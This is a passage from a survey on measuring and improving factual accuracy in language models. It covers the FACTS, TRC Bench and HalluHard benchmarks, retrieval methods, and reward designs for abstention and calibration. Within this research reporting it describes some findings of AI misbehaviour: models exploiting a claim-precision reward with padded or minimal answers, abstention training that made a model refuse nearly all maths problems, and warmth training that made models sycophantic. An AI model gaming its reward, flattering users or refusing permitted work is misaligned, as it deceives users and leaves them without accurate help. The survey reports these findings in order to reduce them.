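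The Parametric questions cover topics that many users have asked about, such as who played harmonica on the theme song of *The Rockford Files*. *The FACTS Leaderboard* favours the least popular of these topics and keeps only questions that five open-weight models all got wrong. Wikipedia had to contain the answer, so every model probably saw it in training. Gemini 2.5 Pro grades each response three times, and the score is the average. A panel of graders that also included o3 and Grok 4 produced the same ranking.

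Most Search questions require several facts. One asks which film by the creator of *The Sopranos* came out first (*Grave of the Vampire*). All the models use the same search engine, Brave, so the scores reflect how well they search and read, not which engine they have. Three people checked that each answer was correct, unique and unlikely to change within five years. This part therefore barely covers facts that change, like the closed-book tests, although one of the main reasons to search is that facts may have changed since the model's training cutoff.

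The table gives the December 2025 results, in per cent, for the top twelve of the 15 models. The margins of error are about 2 points for most scores and 3.5 for Multimodal. All of these models now have successors.

| Model | FACTS score | Parametric | Search | Grounding | Multimodal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8 | 76.4 | 83.8 | 69.0 | 46.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.1 | 63.2 | 63.9 | 74.2 | 46.9 |
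| GPT-5 | 61.8 | 55.8 | 77.7 | 69.6 | 44.1 |
| Grok 4 | 53.6 | 58.6 | 75.3 | 54.7 | 25.7 |
| o3 | 52.0 | 57.1 | 74.8 | 36.2 | 39.9 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 51.3 | 30.6 | 73.2 | 62.1 | 39.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 50.5 | 51.5 | 64.6 | 45.6 | 40.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50.4 | 30.7 | 60.0 | 69.9 | 41.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 49.4 | 43.2 | 62.4 | 50.0 | 41.8 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet, thinking | 49.1 | 29.0 | 74.5 | 61.8 | 31.1 |
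| Claude 4.1 Opus | 46.5 | 33.2 | 65.0 | 54.8 | 33.1 |
| GPT-5 mini | 45.9 | 16.0 | 67.9 | 58.3 | 41.5 |

Gemini 3 Pro led on Parametric and Search but came fourth on Grounding, five points behind the older Gemini 2.5 Pro. OpenAI's o3 came fourth on both Parametric and Search but second from last on Grounding. Grounding measures faithfulness to the document, so a response fails if it adds a fact the document doesn't contain, even a true one, and a model with broad knowledge can score badly by including that knowledge in its responses.

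Search also narrows the gap between small and large models. GPT-5 mini trailed GPT-5 by 40 points on Parametric, where it declined to answer two-thirds of the questions, but by only 10 points on Search. Claude 4.5 Opus rose from tenth place on Parametric to sixth on Search. It declined to answer 17% of the Search questions and was right on 88.2% of those it attempted, slightly more than Gemini 3 Pro (87.6%).

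Gemini 3 Pro scored 76.4% from memory and 83.8% with search, but the two parts use different questions, so the difference of about seven points doesn't measure the effect of search. To measure that, researchers have to give the same model the same questions with and without search, as HalluHard does.

### The Grounding and Multimodal judges

Two models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, judge whether each Grounding response is faithful to its document, and the score is the average of their verdicts. A faithful response also fails if it is useless, such as a summary of a financial report that attributes a fall in revenue to "challenges" without naming any.

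The judges make many mistakes. The researchers tested them on 320 human-labelled responses, and the counts below follow from the published precision and recall.

| Judge | Unfaithful responses caught, of 68 | Faithful responses wrongly failed, of 252 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33 | 42 |
| GPT-5 | 46 | 69 |

If the judges made errors at the same rates on the leaderboard, a model whose responses were all faithful would score only about 78%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's 74.2% may therefore be close to the highest achievable score, and the remaining 26% is not a good estimate of how often its responses were unfaithful.

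The change of judges also explains why the scores appear to have fallen. The best model scored 83.6% on the original version of the test (Google DeepMind, 2024), while the best on the new version scored 74.2% on the same prompts. The three original judges detected only 10 to 20 of the 68 unfaithful responses, so they missed many more errors than the new judges do.

For Multimodal, people wrote a list of facts for each image and marked some as essential. A judge checks whether the response covers most of the essential facts and whether it contradicts the list, the image or common knowledge. One response correctly described a mural of the letters A to I, including the yellow H and I that spell "HI", but failed because it said the artist's signature was white when it was black.

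GPT-5 avoided contradictions more often than Gemini 3 Pro (65% vs. 57%) but covered the essential facts less often (60% vs. 68%). Grok 4 covered the essential facts 58% of the time, but only 32% of its responses were free of contradictions, so its low Multimodal score comes mainly from false statements rather than omissions.

### TRC Bench

Zhou and colleagues' own factuality test measures how models handle false documents. It takes 50 questions from the RGB benchmark and replaces the retrieved documents with false ones that look relevant. Many of the false documents contain a subtle error about a time, place or event. The prompt warns the model that the documents may be false and tells it to decline if they don't contain the answer. The score is the share of responses that don't include the planted false answer.

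The table compares these scores with scores from a separate citation test, in which the model receives ten documents and must cite the ones that support its answer.

| Model | Avoids the false answer | Citation score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.0% | 86.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 72.0% | 95.9 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 57.1% | 95.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 56.0% | 96.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50.0% | 91.1 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 36.0% | 88.9 |
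| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 34.0% | 78.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 30.0% | 95.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 4.0% | 92.5 |
| Ten smaller open models | 0–6% | 11.4–77.2 |

Qwen3.5-27B cited documents better than Gemini 3.1 Pro but almost always repeated the false answer when the documents contained one, so a model can cite well and still be misled by false documents.

The sample is too small to rank the leading models. For a score *p* on *n* questions, the 95% margin of error is about

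1.96 × √( *p*(1 − *p*) / *n* )

With *p* = 0.74 and *n* = 50, this is 12 percentage points. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 were one question apart. Even the 18-point gap between Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 is about as large as chance could produce. The gap between the leading models and the open ones is far too large to be due to chance. However, the open models had at most 27 billion parameters, so the comparison is weak evidence about the largest open models.

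A more serious weakness is that the scoring passes any response that doesn't include the planted false answer. A model that declined every question would score 100%, and a different wrong answer would also pass. If the check is a simple search for the planted name, a response such as "The documents say Gove, but it was Johnson" would fail, even though openly correcting the documents would help the reader most.

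This test covers only one of the four requirements in Zhou and colleagues' definition, truthfulness, and covers it only partly. It doesn't check whether the model contradicts itself, warns about outdated information or keeps to the limits of a request. The scores are best read as a measure of resistance to false documents, not of factuality in general.

The test gives the model a fixed set of false documents. A model with web access could look for another source, so 74% may understate how well Gemini 3.1 Pro would do in practice.

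### Whether web search reduces errors

Fan and colleagues ran two models on HalluHard with and without web search, using each provider's default search settings. The table gives the hallucination rates.

| Subject | Claude Opus 4.5 | With search | GPT-5.2, thinking | With search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
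| Coding | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

Search clearly lowers error rates overall, with reductions in six of the eight comparisons, some of more than 50 points. Error rates rose by 2.1 points for GPT-5.2 on legal cases and by 3.3 points for Claude on coding. The legal rates are based on at most 1,500 claims each and the coding rates on 600 answers, so chance could produce differences of about 3 points on legal cases and 5 points on coding. The results therefore don't show that search made either model worse.

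The benefit came largely from better references. For the research questions, Fan and colleagues separately report how often the reference was wrong. Subtracting this from the total gives the share of claims whose reference was correct but didn't support them.

| Model | Wrong reference | Correct reference, unsupported claim |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, thinking | 28.1% | 47.2% |
| GPT-5.2, thinking, with search | 6.4% | 46.2% |
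| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 45.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with search | 7.0% | 22.6% |

Almost all of GPT-5.2's improvement came from citing papers correctly. It still attached unsupported claims to real papers about as often as before. These unsupported claims are arguably harder for users to catch, because the link works and the paper is on the right subject. HalluHard's *Hallucination Benchmark Leaderboard* also reports that the remaining difficulty is making claims that the cited source supports, especially when the source is a research paper in PDF form.

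Fan and colleagues explain that the models couldn't open PDF files from the links they found, so they often had to write about papers they hadn't read in full. Claude cited more encyclopedic sources, while GPT-5.2 more often found research papers. Claude's rate may therefore be lower partly because it chose sources it could open, rather than because it took greater care with the same sources.

Hallucination rates also depend on how difficult the questions are. OpenAI tested five models with browsing on the easier LongFact and FActScore questions, and all five had average hallucination rates below 6%.

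### Retrieval on demand

In the simplest form of retrieval, the system searches once with the user's question and gives the model whatever it finds. This adds needless text to easy questions. It also does badly on questions like the one about *The Sopranos*, because a page about *Grave of the Vampire* may not mention the series. The model first has to find out that David Chase created the series, then search for the films he wrote and compare their dates.

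Zhou and colleagues review several methods that let the model decide when to search and what for:

- **FLARE** searches when the model's confidence in what it is writing is low, and otherwise uses the model's memory.
- **Self-RAG** has the model write special markers that indicate whether it needs a document. The model then selects the most informative one.
- **Self-Ask** splits a question into smaller ones and searches for the answer to each.
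- **ReAct** alternates between reasoning and actions such as searching, so each result can shape the next query.

A search agent combines these abilities. It plans a search, reads the results, looks for gaps and searches again. SCMRAG, for example, builds a graph of the facts it has found and searches outside sources when information is missing.

These methods reduce irrelevant text and make multi-step questions easier to answer. But a low-confidence trigger like FLARE's won't catch outdated facts to which the model assigns high probability, such as Keir Starmer being prime minister. A better trigger for these is whether the fact could have changed since the model's training cutoff.

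When an agent searches in steps, an early error can also affect later searches. If the agent misidentifies the creator of *The Sopranos*, every later search will be about the wrong person. *Web Retrieval Flusters LLMs*, an article about chatbots and news questions, describes other causes of wrong answers. The question may contain a false detail, the search may return a document without the necessary facts, or the model may be poor at reading the document's language. Searching more often helps with only some of these problems. On FACTS Search, Grok 4 Fast averaged 4.7 searches per question and scored 67.3%, while Gemini 3 Pro averaged 3.4 and scored 83.8%.

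The FACTS questions each have a single short answer, so an agent can stop when it finds it. Google DeepMind's *Evals* page describes a harder test, DeepSearchQA, with 900 tasks that require complete lists of answers, so the agent also has to judge when it has found everything.

Even good documents can disagree. One way to handle this is to have the model read them separately. REPLUG pairs the question with one document at a time and merges the resulting probabilities for the next word. RobustRAG produces a separate answer from each document and then combines the answers, so that one false document can't determine the result. If four documents name Boris Johnson and a doctored one names Michael Gove, the final answer is still Johnson. MADAM-RAG instead has several AI agents debate the evidence before combining their answers, which can also help when an ambiguous question has more than one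 valid answer.

Reading documents separately makes it harder to answer questions that need facts from two of them. The method also works only if most of the documents are right, so it would not help on TRC Bench, where all of them are false. Many web pages contain text copied from other pages, and ten copies of the same error would outweigh a single accurate source.

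## Training models to be truthful and to abstain

Search can supply facts that a model lacks, but the model's training largely determines whether it guesses when it has no answer. Training a model to state facts it hasn't already learned can damage its recall of earlier knowledge, and rewarding only right answers removes nearly all of its abstentions. Better training data and rewards reduce both problems, although most published experiments use small models.

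### Fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts

The example answers in supervised fine-tuning may contain facts that pretraining never taught the model. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested what this does to PaLM 2-S, a base model from Google. They put each question to the model with ten different sets of worked examples, and recorded its most likely answer and 16 random samples each time. This gave four categories:

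- **HighlyKnown:** the most likely answer is always right.
- **MaybeKnown:** the most likely answer is sometimes right.
- **WeaklyKnown:** only some of the random samples are right.
- **Unknown:** the model never gives the right answer.

They then fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of Unknown examples. The model learned these examples much more slowly than the others. They did almost no harm if training stopped when accuracy on separate questions peaked, after 5 to 10 passes through the data, because the model had learned few of them by then. After 50 passes, it had learned them all and answered fewer test questions correctly. The test questions didn't overlap with the training questions, so the model had become worse at using what it knew from pretraining.

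A simple formula fitted the results well:

accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3*k* − 8.3*u*

Here *k* and *u* are the shares of the training set made up of known and unknown examples that the model has learned. If half the examples are known and half unknown, a model that has learned only the known ones should score about 40.6%, and one that has learned them all about 36.4%. Training only on Unknown examples lowered accuracy far more. Accuracy on HighlyKnown test questions was 95.6% when training stopped early and 55.8% after 50 passes.

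Training on MaybeKnown worked better than training on any other single category, including HighlyKnown. This makes sense if, as Calderon and colleagues found, many errors come from facts that a model has stored but can't reliably recall.

New facts seem to do this damage by interfering with similar facts that the model has already stored. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) taught models invented facts about either places with realistic names, such as "Bergadena", or random codes, such as "Loc_fcfb42". The realistic names made models forget facts about real places such as Milan, while the codes caused almost no forgetting, even with a million new facts. A common explanation for the damage is that the model learns a habit of answering without knowledge, but both kinds of invented facts should encourage that habit equally.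 The experiment counts only questions that the model could answer before, so the habit may still matter for questions it could never answer.

Kaplan and colleagues also compared ways to prevent the damage, using a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts.

| Training | New facts learned | Accuracy on known facts left out of training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 94.6% | 78.0% |
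| Attention layers only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| Self-distillation | Within 1.5 points of ordinary fine-tuning | About 91% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, known facts only | – | 95.8% |

Developers who want to teach a format but no new facts can update only the attention layers, which move information between words. Self-distillation penalises differences between the model's output probabilities and those of an earlier, frozen copy, so the model can learn new facts with little forgetting. Both methods also reduced forgetting on ordinary instruction data, where accuracy on known facts fell 7.4 points from its peak under ordinary fine-tuning, 1.7 under self-distillation and 0.9 when only the attention layers were updated.

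### Training examples that say "I don't know"

A model that sees only confident answers in fine-tuning gets no practice at abstaining. Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023), in *R-Tuning*, built training data that reflect what a particular model knows:

1. The model answers every training question once.
2. A program compares each answer with the reference answer.
3. If they match, the training example gets the ending "I am sure". If not, it keeps the correct answer but ends with "I am unsure".

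In one variant, the expression of uncertainty replaces the answer. Another variant sorts the questions without reference answers. It samples ten responses to each question and labels the half of the questions with the most varied responses as unsure.

The method usually made a model's confidence a better guide to which answers were right. On unfamiliar topics from ParaRel, a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model trained this way scored 77.3 for ranking right answers above wrong ones, compared with 64.1 after ordinary fine-tuning. But the 7-billion-parameter version scored 74.6, below the 78.1 from ordinary fine-tuning.

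One attempt is a crude test of knowledge. If a model has a 30% chance of answering a question correctly, the question would get the "unsure" label 70% of the time. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) sampled 256 responses for their version of R-Tuning and used "I don't know" as the answer only if every response was wrong. This has the opposite weakness, because a question the model gets right once in 256 attempts still counts as known.

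Refusal training can also make models refuse far too often. Wei, Yang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and then gave it school maths problems from GSM8K.

| Training on CRAG | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.0% | 16.3% | 0.7% |
| Reference answers | 16.3% | 83.7% | 0% |
| R-Tuning | 2.4% | 6.4% | 91.3% |
| The model's own reasoning, including some "I don't know" conclusions | 79.5% | 19.6% | 0.9% |

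The R-Tuning model refused nearly everything, including problems the original model could solve. But the model trained on reference answers alone had also lost most of its ability to do maths, presumably because it had learned to answer without working through the problem. So many of the refusals may have been justified for a model that could no longer do the maths. The model trained on its own written reasoning kept most of its ability and rarely refused.

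### Ranking answers by their claims

Preference training shows a model a better and a worse answer to the same request. In *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) produced such pairs without human raters. They had a Llama model write ten short biographies of each of 296 people and scored every biography for truthfulness. In each of the 45 possible pairs per person, they marked the higher-scoring biography as the better answer.

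They scored the biographies in two ways. The first used FActScore, the share of claims that Wikipedia supports. The second needed no outside source. A language model turned each claim into a question, such as which instrument Yo-Yo Ma plays, and the Llama model answered it 20 times. The claim's score was the share of responses that gave the most common answer, so a falsehood that the model repeats every time gets the highest possible score.

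They then trained on the pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO). If π is the probability that the model gives to an answer, π₀ the probability before training, and *y*₁ the preferred answer to *y*₂, the loss is

−ln σ( β [ ln(π(*y*₁)/π₀(*y*₁)) − ln(π(*y*₂)/π₀(*y*₂)) ] )

where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)) and β controls how far the model may move from its starting point. The loss begins at 0.69. With β at 0.1, doubling the probability of the better answer and halving that of the worse one lowers it to 0.63.

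The resulting 7-billion-parameter model's error rate was 58% lower than that of Llama 2's chat version on biographies and 40% lower on medical questions. The tests also used FActScore, so the version trained on it had an advantage. Training on FActScore was the only method tested that produced both more correct statements and fewer false ones in both subjects.

Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) showed in *FLAME* that the source of training answers matters as much as their accuracy. They had Llama 2 7B write biographies with and without retrieval, then trained the model on these biographies.

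| Model | FActScore | Correct claims per biography | False claims per biography |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.1 | 14.4 | 22.0 |
| Base model with retrieval | 55.4 | 18.6 | 15.9 |
| Fine-tuned on its own biographies | 37.9 | 13.4 | 21.8 |
| Fine-tuned on biographies written with retrieval | 35.7 | 13.5 | 23.7 |
| DPO on its own biographies, ranked by FActScore | 41.6 | 15.4 | 20.7 |
| DPO preferring biographies written with retrieval | 23.5 | 12.7 | 34.9 |

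The biographies written with retrieval were the most accurate, but training the model to prefer them produced by far the worst results. Those biographies contained facts the model hadn't learned, so the training taught it to write detailed biographies even when it lacked the facts.

The full FLAME method therefore trains a model mostly on what it already knows. The method first separates requests that need facts, such as a history of coffee, from those that don't, such as a story about a pig on the moon. For factual requests, fine-tuning uses the model's own answers instead of human ones. Preference training then uses two sets of answer pairs, one ranked for general quality and the other ranked by fact-checking their claims.

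With a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, FLAME raised the FActScore on biographies from 42.3 under standard training to 47.9. False claims fell from 35.0 to 28.5 per biography, while correct ones rose slightly. On general requests, a judge model preferred its answers 51.2% of the time, so the gain didn't make the model less helpful. Using only the factual pairs in preference training, without FLAME's changes to fine-tuning, reduced false claims further, to 23.9, but the judge preferred that model's answers only 40.8% of the time.

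### What each reward encourages

Preference pairs usually stay fixed during training, whereas reinforcement learning scores new responses as the model produces them. Whether the model learns to guess depends on how the reward for guessing compares with the reward for abstaining. The table gives expected rewards for a model that assigns its answer a 30% probability of being correct.

| Reward | Answering | Abstaining |
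|---|---|---|
| 1 if right, 0 otherwise | 0.30 | 0 |
| 1 if right, −1 otherwise | −0.40 | −1 |
| 1 if right, 0 for abstaining, −1 if wrong | −0.40 | 0 |
| Calibration reward, stating 30% confidence | 0.09 | 0 |
| Calibration reward, stating 90% confidence | −0.27 | 0 |
| Claim-level reward, for one more claim in an answer with 16 of 20 claims supported | −0.02 | 0 |

Both right-or-wrong rewards favour guessing. The second penalises errors, but this doesn't discourage guessing because it penalises abstaining equally. Only the three-way reward and the claim-level reward favour leaving the guess out, while the calibration reward favours an answer with an honest statement of doubt.

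### Sparing abstention

TruthRL combines the three-way reward with GRPO, a training algorithm that has the model answer each question several times and reinforces the responses that score above the group's average. Suppose ten responses include three right answers, six wrong ones and one "I don't know". Their average reward is −0.3, so the abstention scores above average and becomes more likely. With six right answers and three wrong ones, the average is 0.3 and the abstention becomes less likely. The model thus learns to abstain on questions it usually gets wrong, without anyone labelling those questions in advance.

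The table shows results on CRAG for Llama 3.1 8B. Wrong answers are reported as a share of all questions, unlike the hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience.

| Training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Correct, with documents | Wrong, with documents | Abstained, with documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.1% | 44.5% | 15.4% | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 42.8% | 57.2% | 0% | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
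| Three-way reward | 38.7% | 16.3% | 45.0% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |

Without documents, the right-or-wrong reward raised the share of correct answers by 2.7 points and the share of wrong ones by 12.7. The three-way reward lowered correct answers by 1.4 points and wrong ones by 28.2. With documents, the three-way reward increased correct answers and reduced wrong ones. It also didn't harm performance in maths, where the model answered 84.6% of GSM8K problems correctly and abstained on 2.7%.

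Wei, Yang and colleagues also tried other rewards for abstaining. With a reward of *r*, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining when the model's confidence in its answer is above (1 + *r*)/2.

| Reward for abstaining | Answering pays above | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

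They conclude that a reward of zero for abstaining gives the best balance. But their measure, correct minus wrong answers, also values an abstention at zero. If an abstention were worth half a right answer, the reward of 0.5 would score higher, at 51.6 points to 49.2. A developer should therefore choose the reward according to how much harm wrong answers do, as with the penalties in a benchmark.

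A more elaborate version of the reward gave extra credit for abstaining on questions the model couldn't answer before training. It did slightly worse than the simple version. Wei, Yang and colleagues suggest this is because the model's knowledge changes during training while the list of unanswerable questions stays the same.

### Rewarding calibrated confidence

Abstention gives the user no answer at all, even when a 30% guess would be a useful lead. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, instead have the model give an answer and state its confidence *q*. Their method, RLCR, uses the reward

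*R* = *c* − (*q* − *c*)²

where *c* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer has probability *p* of being right, the best confidence to state is *q* = *p*, which gives an expected reward of *p*². This rises with *p*, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

Not every other measure of calibration can replace the squared error. With a logarithmic score, a guess honestly stated with 30% confidence would have an expected reward of −0.31. The model could get a higher reward, zero, by giving an answer certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence.

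Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, a set of questions that each require several facts, after removing some of the supporting documents. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy.

| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy on other datasets | Calibration error on other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
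| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

RLCR almost eliminated miscalibration on HotpotQA, though accuracy was 0.9 points lower. On other datasets the model's stated confidence was still off by 21 points on average, but the right-or-wrong reward made calibration worse than it was before training.

A model can be well calibrated even if its confidence figures don't separate right answers from wrong ones. A model that stated 62% for every HotpotQA question would be almost perfectly calibrated and have an average squared error of 0.24. RLCR's error was 0.21, only a little better. The confidence figures are therefore more useful for judging how far to trust the model overall than for spotting individual errors.

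### Rewarding long answers

For long answers, the obvious reward is the share of claims that a checker can support. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) found in *Learning to Reason for Factuality* that models can exploit this reward by writing one safe fact instead of fifty, or by writing many true facts that don't answer the question. When asked who Leon Wildes was, an early version of their model replied that he was an immigration attorney and then gave a long, accurate account of immigration law.

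Their reward adds terms for detail and relevance:

*R* = *F*/(*T* + 1) + λ ln(1 + *F*) + μ*W*

*F* is the number of supported claims, *T* is the total number of claims, and *W* is 1 if a judge model picks the answer over one from the original model and 0 otherwise. VeriScore provides both counts. Chen and colleagues cut its checking time from about two minutes per answer to under five seconds, which made it fast enough to use during training.

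The first term encourages a model to add a claim only if the claim's chance of being right exceeds *F*/(*T* + 1). For an answer with 16 of 20 claims supported, this threshold is 76%, so adding a claim with a 30% chance of being right lowers the expected reward. If only 5 of 20 claims are supported, the threshold is 24%, and adding the same claim raises the expected reward. The threshold is therefore lowest for the least accurate answers. The "+1", which prevents division by zero, also favours longer answers, since an answer consisting of one true claim scores 0.5 and one consisting of fifty scores 0.98.

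Chen and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B with different weights and averaged the results over six benchmarks. The last column shows how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer over the original model's.

| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | – |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
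| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance (μ = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01, μ = 0.1) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1, μ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

The second reward produced the best claim counts but the least helpful answers, so claim counts alone can't show whether this kind of training has worked. The main model's reward combines precision and relevance, with no separate weight for detail. An earlier DPO version had almost the same precision, 67.8%, but GPT-4o preferred its answers only 37.8% of the time. No humans checked the claims. VeriScore was used both to guide the training and to measure the result, although with different checking models.

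Other researchers have simplified the reward or limited the effect of length. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) uses a single yes-or-no reward for the whole response, based on a check against retrieved documents. For its DPO comparison, it accepts only pairs of answers whose lengths differ by less than 10%, so that the model can't learn that shorter is better. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses this reward and the one from Chen and colleagues as the baselines for its method.

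### FAITH

Dong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *FAITH*, combine several of these ideas. They tell the model how well it seems to know the answer in words rather than as a numerical confidence. To estimate this "knowledge state", they sample six answers to each training question and check whether any is right and whether all six mean the same thing.

| | All six answers agree | Answers differ |
|---|---|---|
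| At least one is right | Has knowledge, honest | Has knowledge, not honest |
| None is right | Lacks knowledge, honest | Lacks knowledge, not honest |

The labels are questionable. A model that gives the same false answer six times counts as "honest", although repeating an answer is not evidence of honesty in the ordinary sense. The test for knowledge is also easy to pass, since a model with a 30% chance of being right on each attempt would give at least one right answer in six about 88% of the time.

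Training and use then involve four steps:

1. The model learns to answer questions when the prompt includes the knowledge state.
2. Reinforcement learning rewards its answers. The reward is 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one, plus a term between −2 and +2 that depends on the knowledge state.
3. A second model learns to predict the knowledge state from the question, which avoids sampling six answers each time.
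4. A third model reads the answer with three passages from Wikipedia and corrects it if necessary.

As the formula is written, the extra term in the reward depends only on the question, so it adds the same amount to a guess and to an abstention. If a guess has a 30% chance of being correct, guessing still earns the model 0.3 more on average than abstaining.

The table gives average results for Llama 3 8B on three question sets. Precision here is the share of known questions that the model answers correctly. Truthfulness is the share of all questions that it either answers correctly from knowledge or declines because it lacks the knowledge.

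| Method | Precision | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 61.5% | 38.2% |
| InFact, the best earlier method | 71.3% | 44.0% |
| FAITH, fine-tuning only | 72.3% | 44.5% |
| FAITH, with reinforcement learning | 73.8% | 45.7% |
| FAITH, with retrieval correction | 74.3% | 45.7% |

FAITH beat the best earlier method by about three points on precision and under two on truthfulness. On WebQuestions, which wasn't used in training, the gains were about one point and half a point, respectively. Precision excludes questions the model doesn't know, so a model could guess at all of those without lowering its precision.

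Retrieval added little on average because the correcting model sometimes replaced right answers with wrong ones. On TriviaQA, 87% of its changes were improvements, but on science questions it lowered a Mistral model's precision from 83.7% to 81.4%. The system also has to run three models for every answer.

### Side effects of other training

Developers train models for many purposes besides factuality, and some of that training, such as training for reasoning, increases errors. Chen and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1's long answers had a precision of 44.7%, compared with 55.0% for DeepSeek-V3, its counterpart without reasoning training. QwQ-32B scored 38.3%, compared with 51.4% for Qwen 2.5 32B. The researchers suggest that developers focus reasoning training on maths and code and neglect facts.

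This is compatible with Calderon and colleagues' finding that thinking helps models recall facts. A model can benefit from thinking and still have learned, from right-or-wrong rewards, to guess when thinking fails. Damani and colleagues' experiment supports this explanation, since the right-or-wrong reward worsened calibration on other datasets with almost no change in accuracy.

OpenAI's o4-mini, a reasoning model from 2025, shows the same behaviour in a commercial product. It abstained on only 1% of SimpleQA questions, according to Kalai and colleagues, while the small thinking version of GPT-5, released later that year, abstained on 52%. Reasoning models can therefore learn to abstain. Progress since then has been uneven. Claude Fable 5.1 guessed more than Fable 5 on AA-Omniscience, while the hallucination rates of Google's leading models fell from very high to very low.

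Training for a friendly tone can also reduce accuracy. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), published in *Nature*, describes experiments that trained five language models to give warmer responses. Their error rates rose by 10 to 30 percentage points on tasks that included medical advice, factual questions and conspiracy theories. The warm models were also more likely to agree with users' false beliefs, particularly when users said they were sad.

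The models did as well as before on standard tests, so a developer who checked only those would have missed the problem. The training apparently left their knowledge intact but made them less likely to state it when it might be unwelcome. This is closer to the lying that the MASK benchmark measures than to ignorance.

### What the laboratories report

Developers publish test results for new models in documents called system cards. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.2 measures errors on prompts that resemble real ChatGPT conversations, with a judge model that can search the web. Aigazine reports these results:

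| Model | Incorrect claims | Responses with at least one major error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 1.5% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.8% | 5.8% |

GPT-5.1 was less accurate than the model it replaced, so new versions don't always make fewer errors. The article describes GPT-5.2's improvement as 30 to 40%, but compared with GPT-5, GPT-5.2 reduced incorrect claims by 27% and responses with a major error by 21%.

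The same model's rate of 53.8% on HalluHard looks far worse because that test requires citations on difficult subjects. OpenAI's figure is the better guide to everyday use, while the HalluHard figure is more relevant to specialist research.

Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview reports closed-book tests. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the card's results, the model answered 60.1% of the questions in 100Q-Hard correctly and gave uncertain answers to 12.9%. If the remaining 27% were wrong, wrong answers were about twice as common as uncertain ones. Claude Opus 4.6 answered 41% correctly. On SimpleQA Verified, Mythos Preview answered 70.2% of the questions correctly, compared with roughly 55% for Gemini 2.5 Pro in September 2025.

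Google DeepMind has reported factual accuracy using its FACTS suite. The three companies used different sets of questions, so their figures can't show whose models are the most accurate. Developers' own results can also contain mistakes. In September 2026, OpenAI corrected GPT-6 Astra's published scores on HealthBench, a test of answers about health, because it had set up the original evaluation incorrectly.
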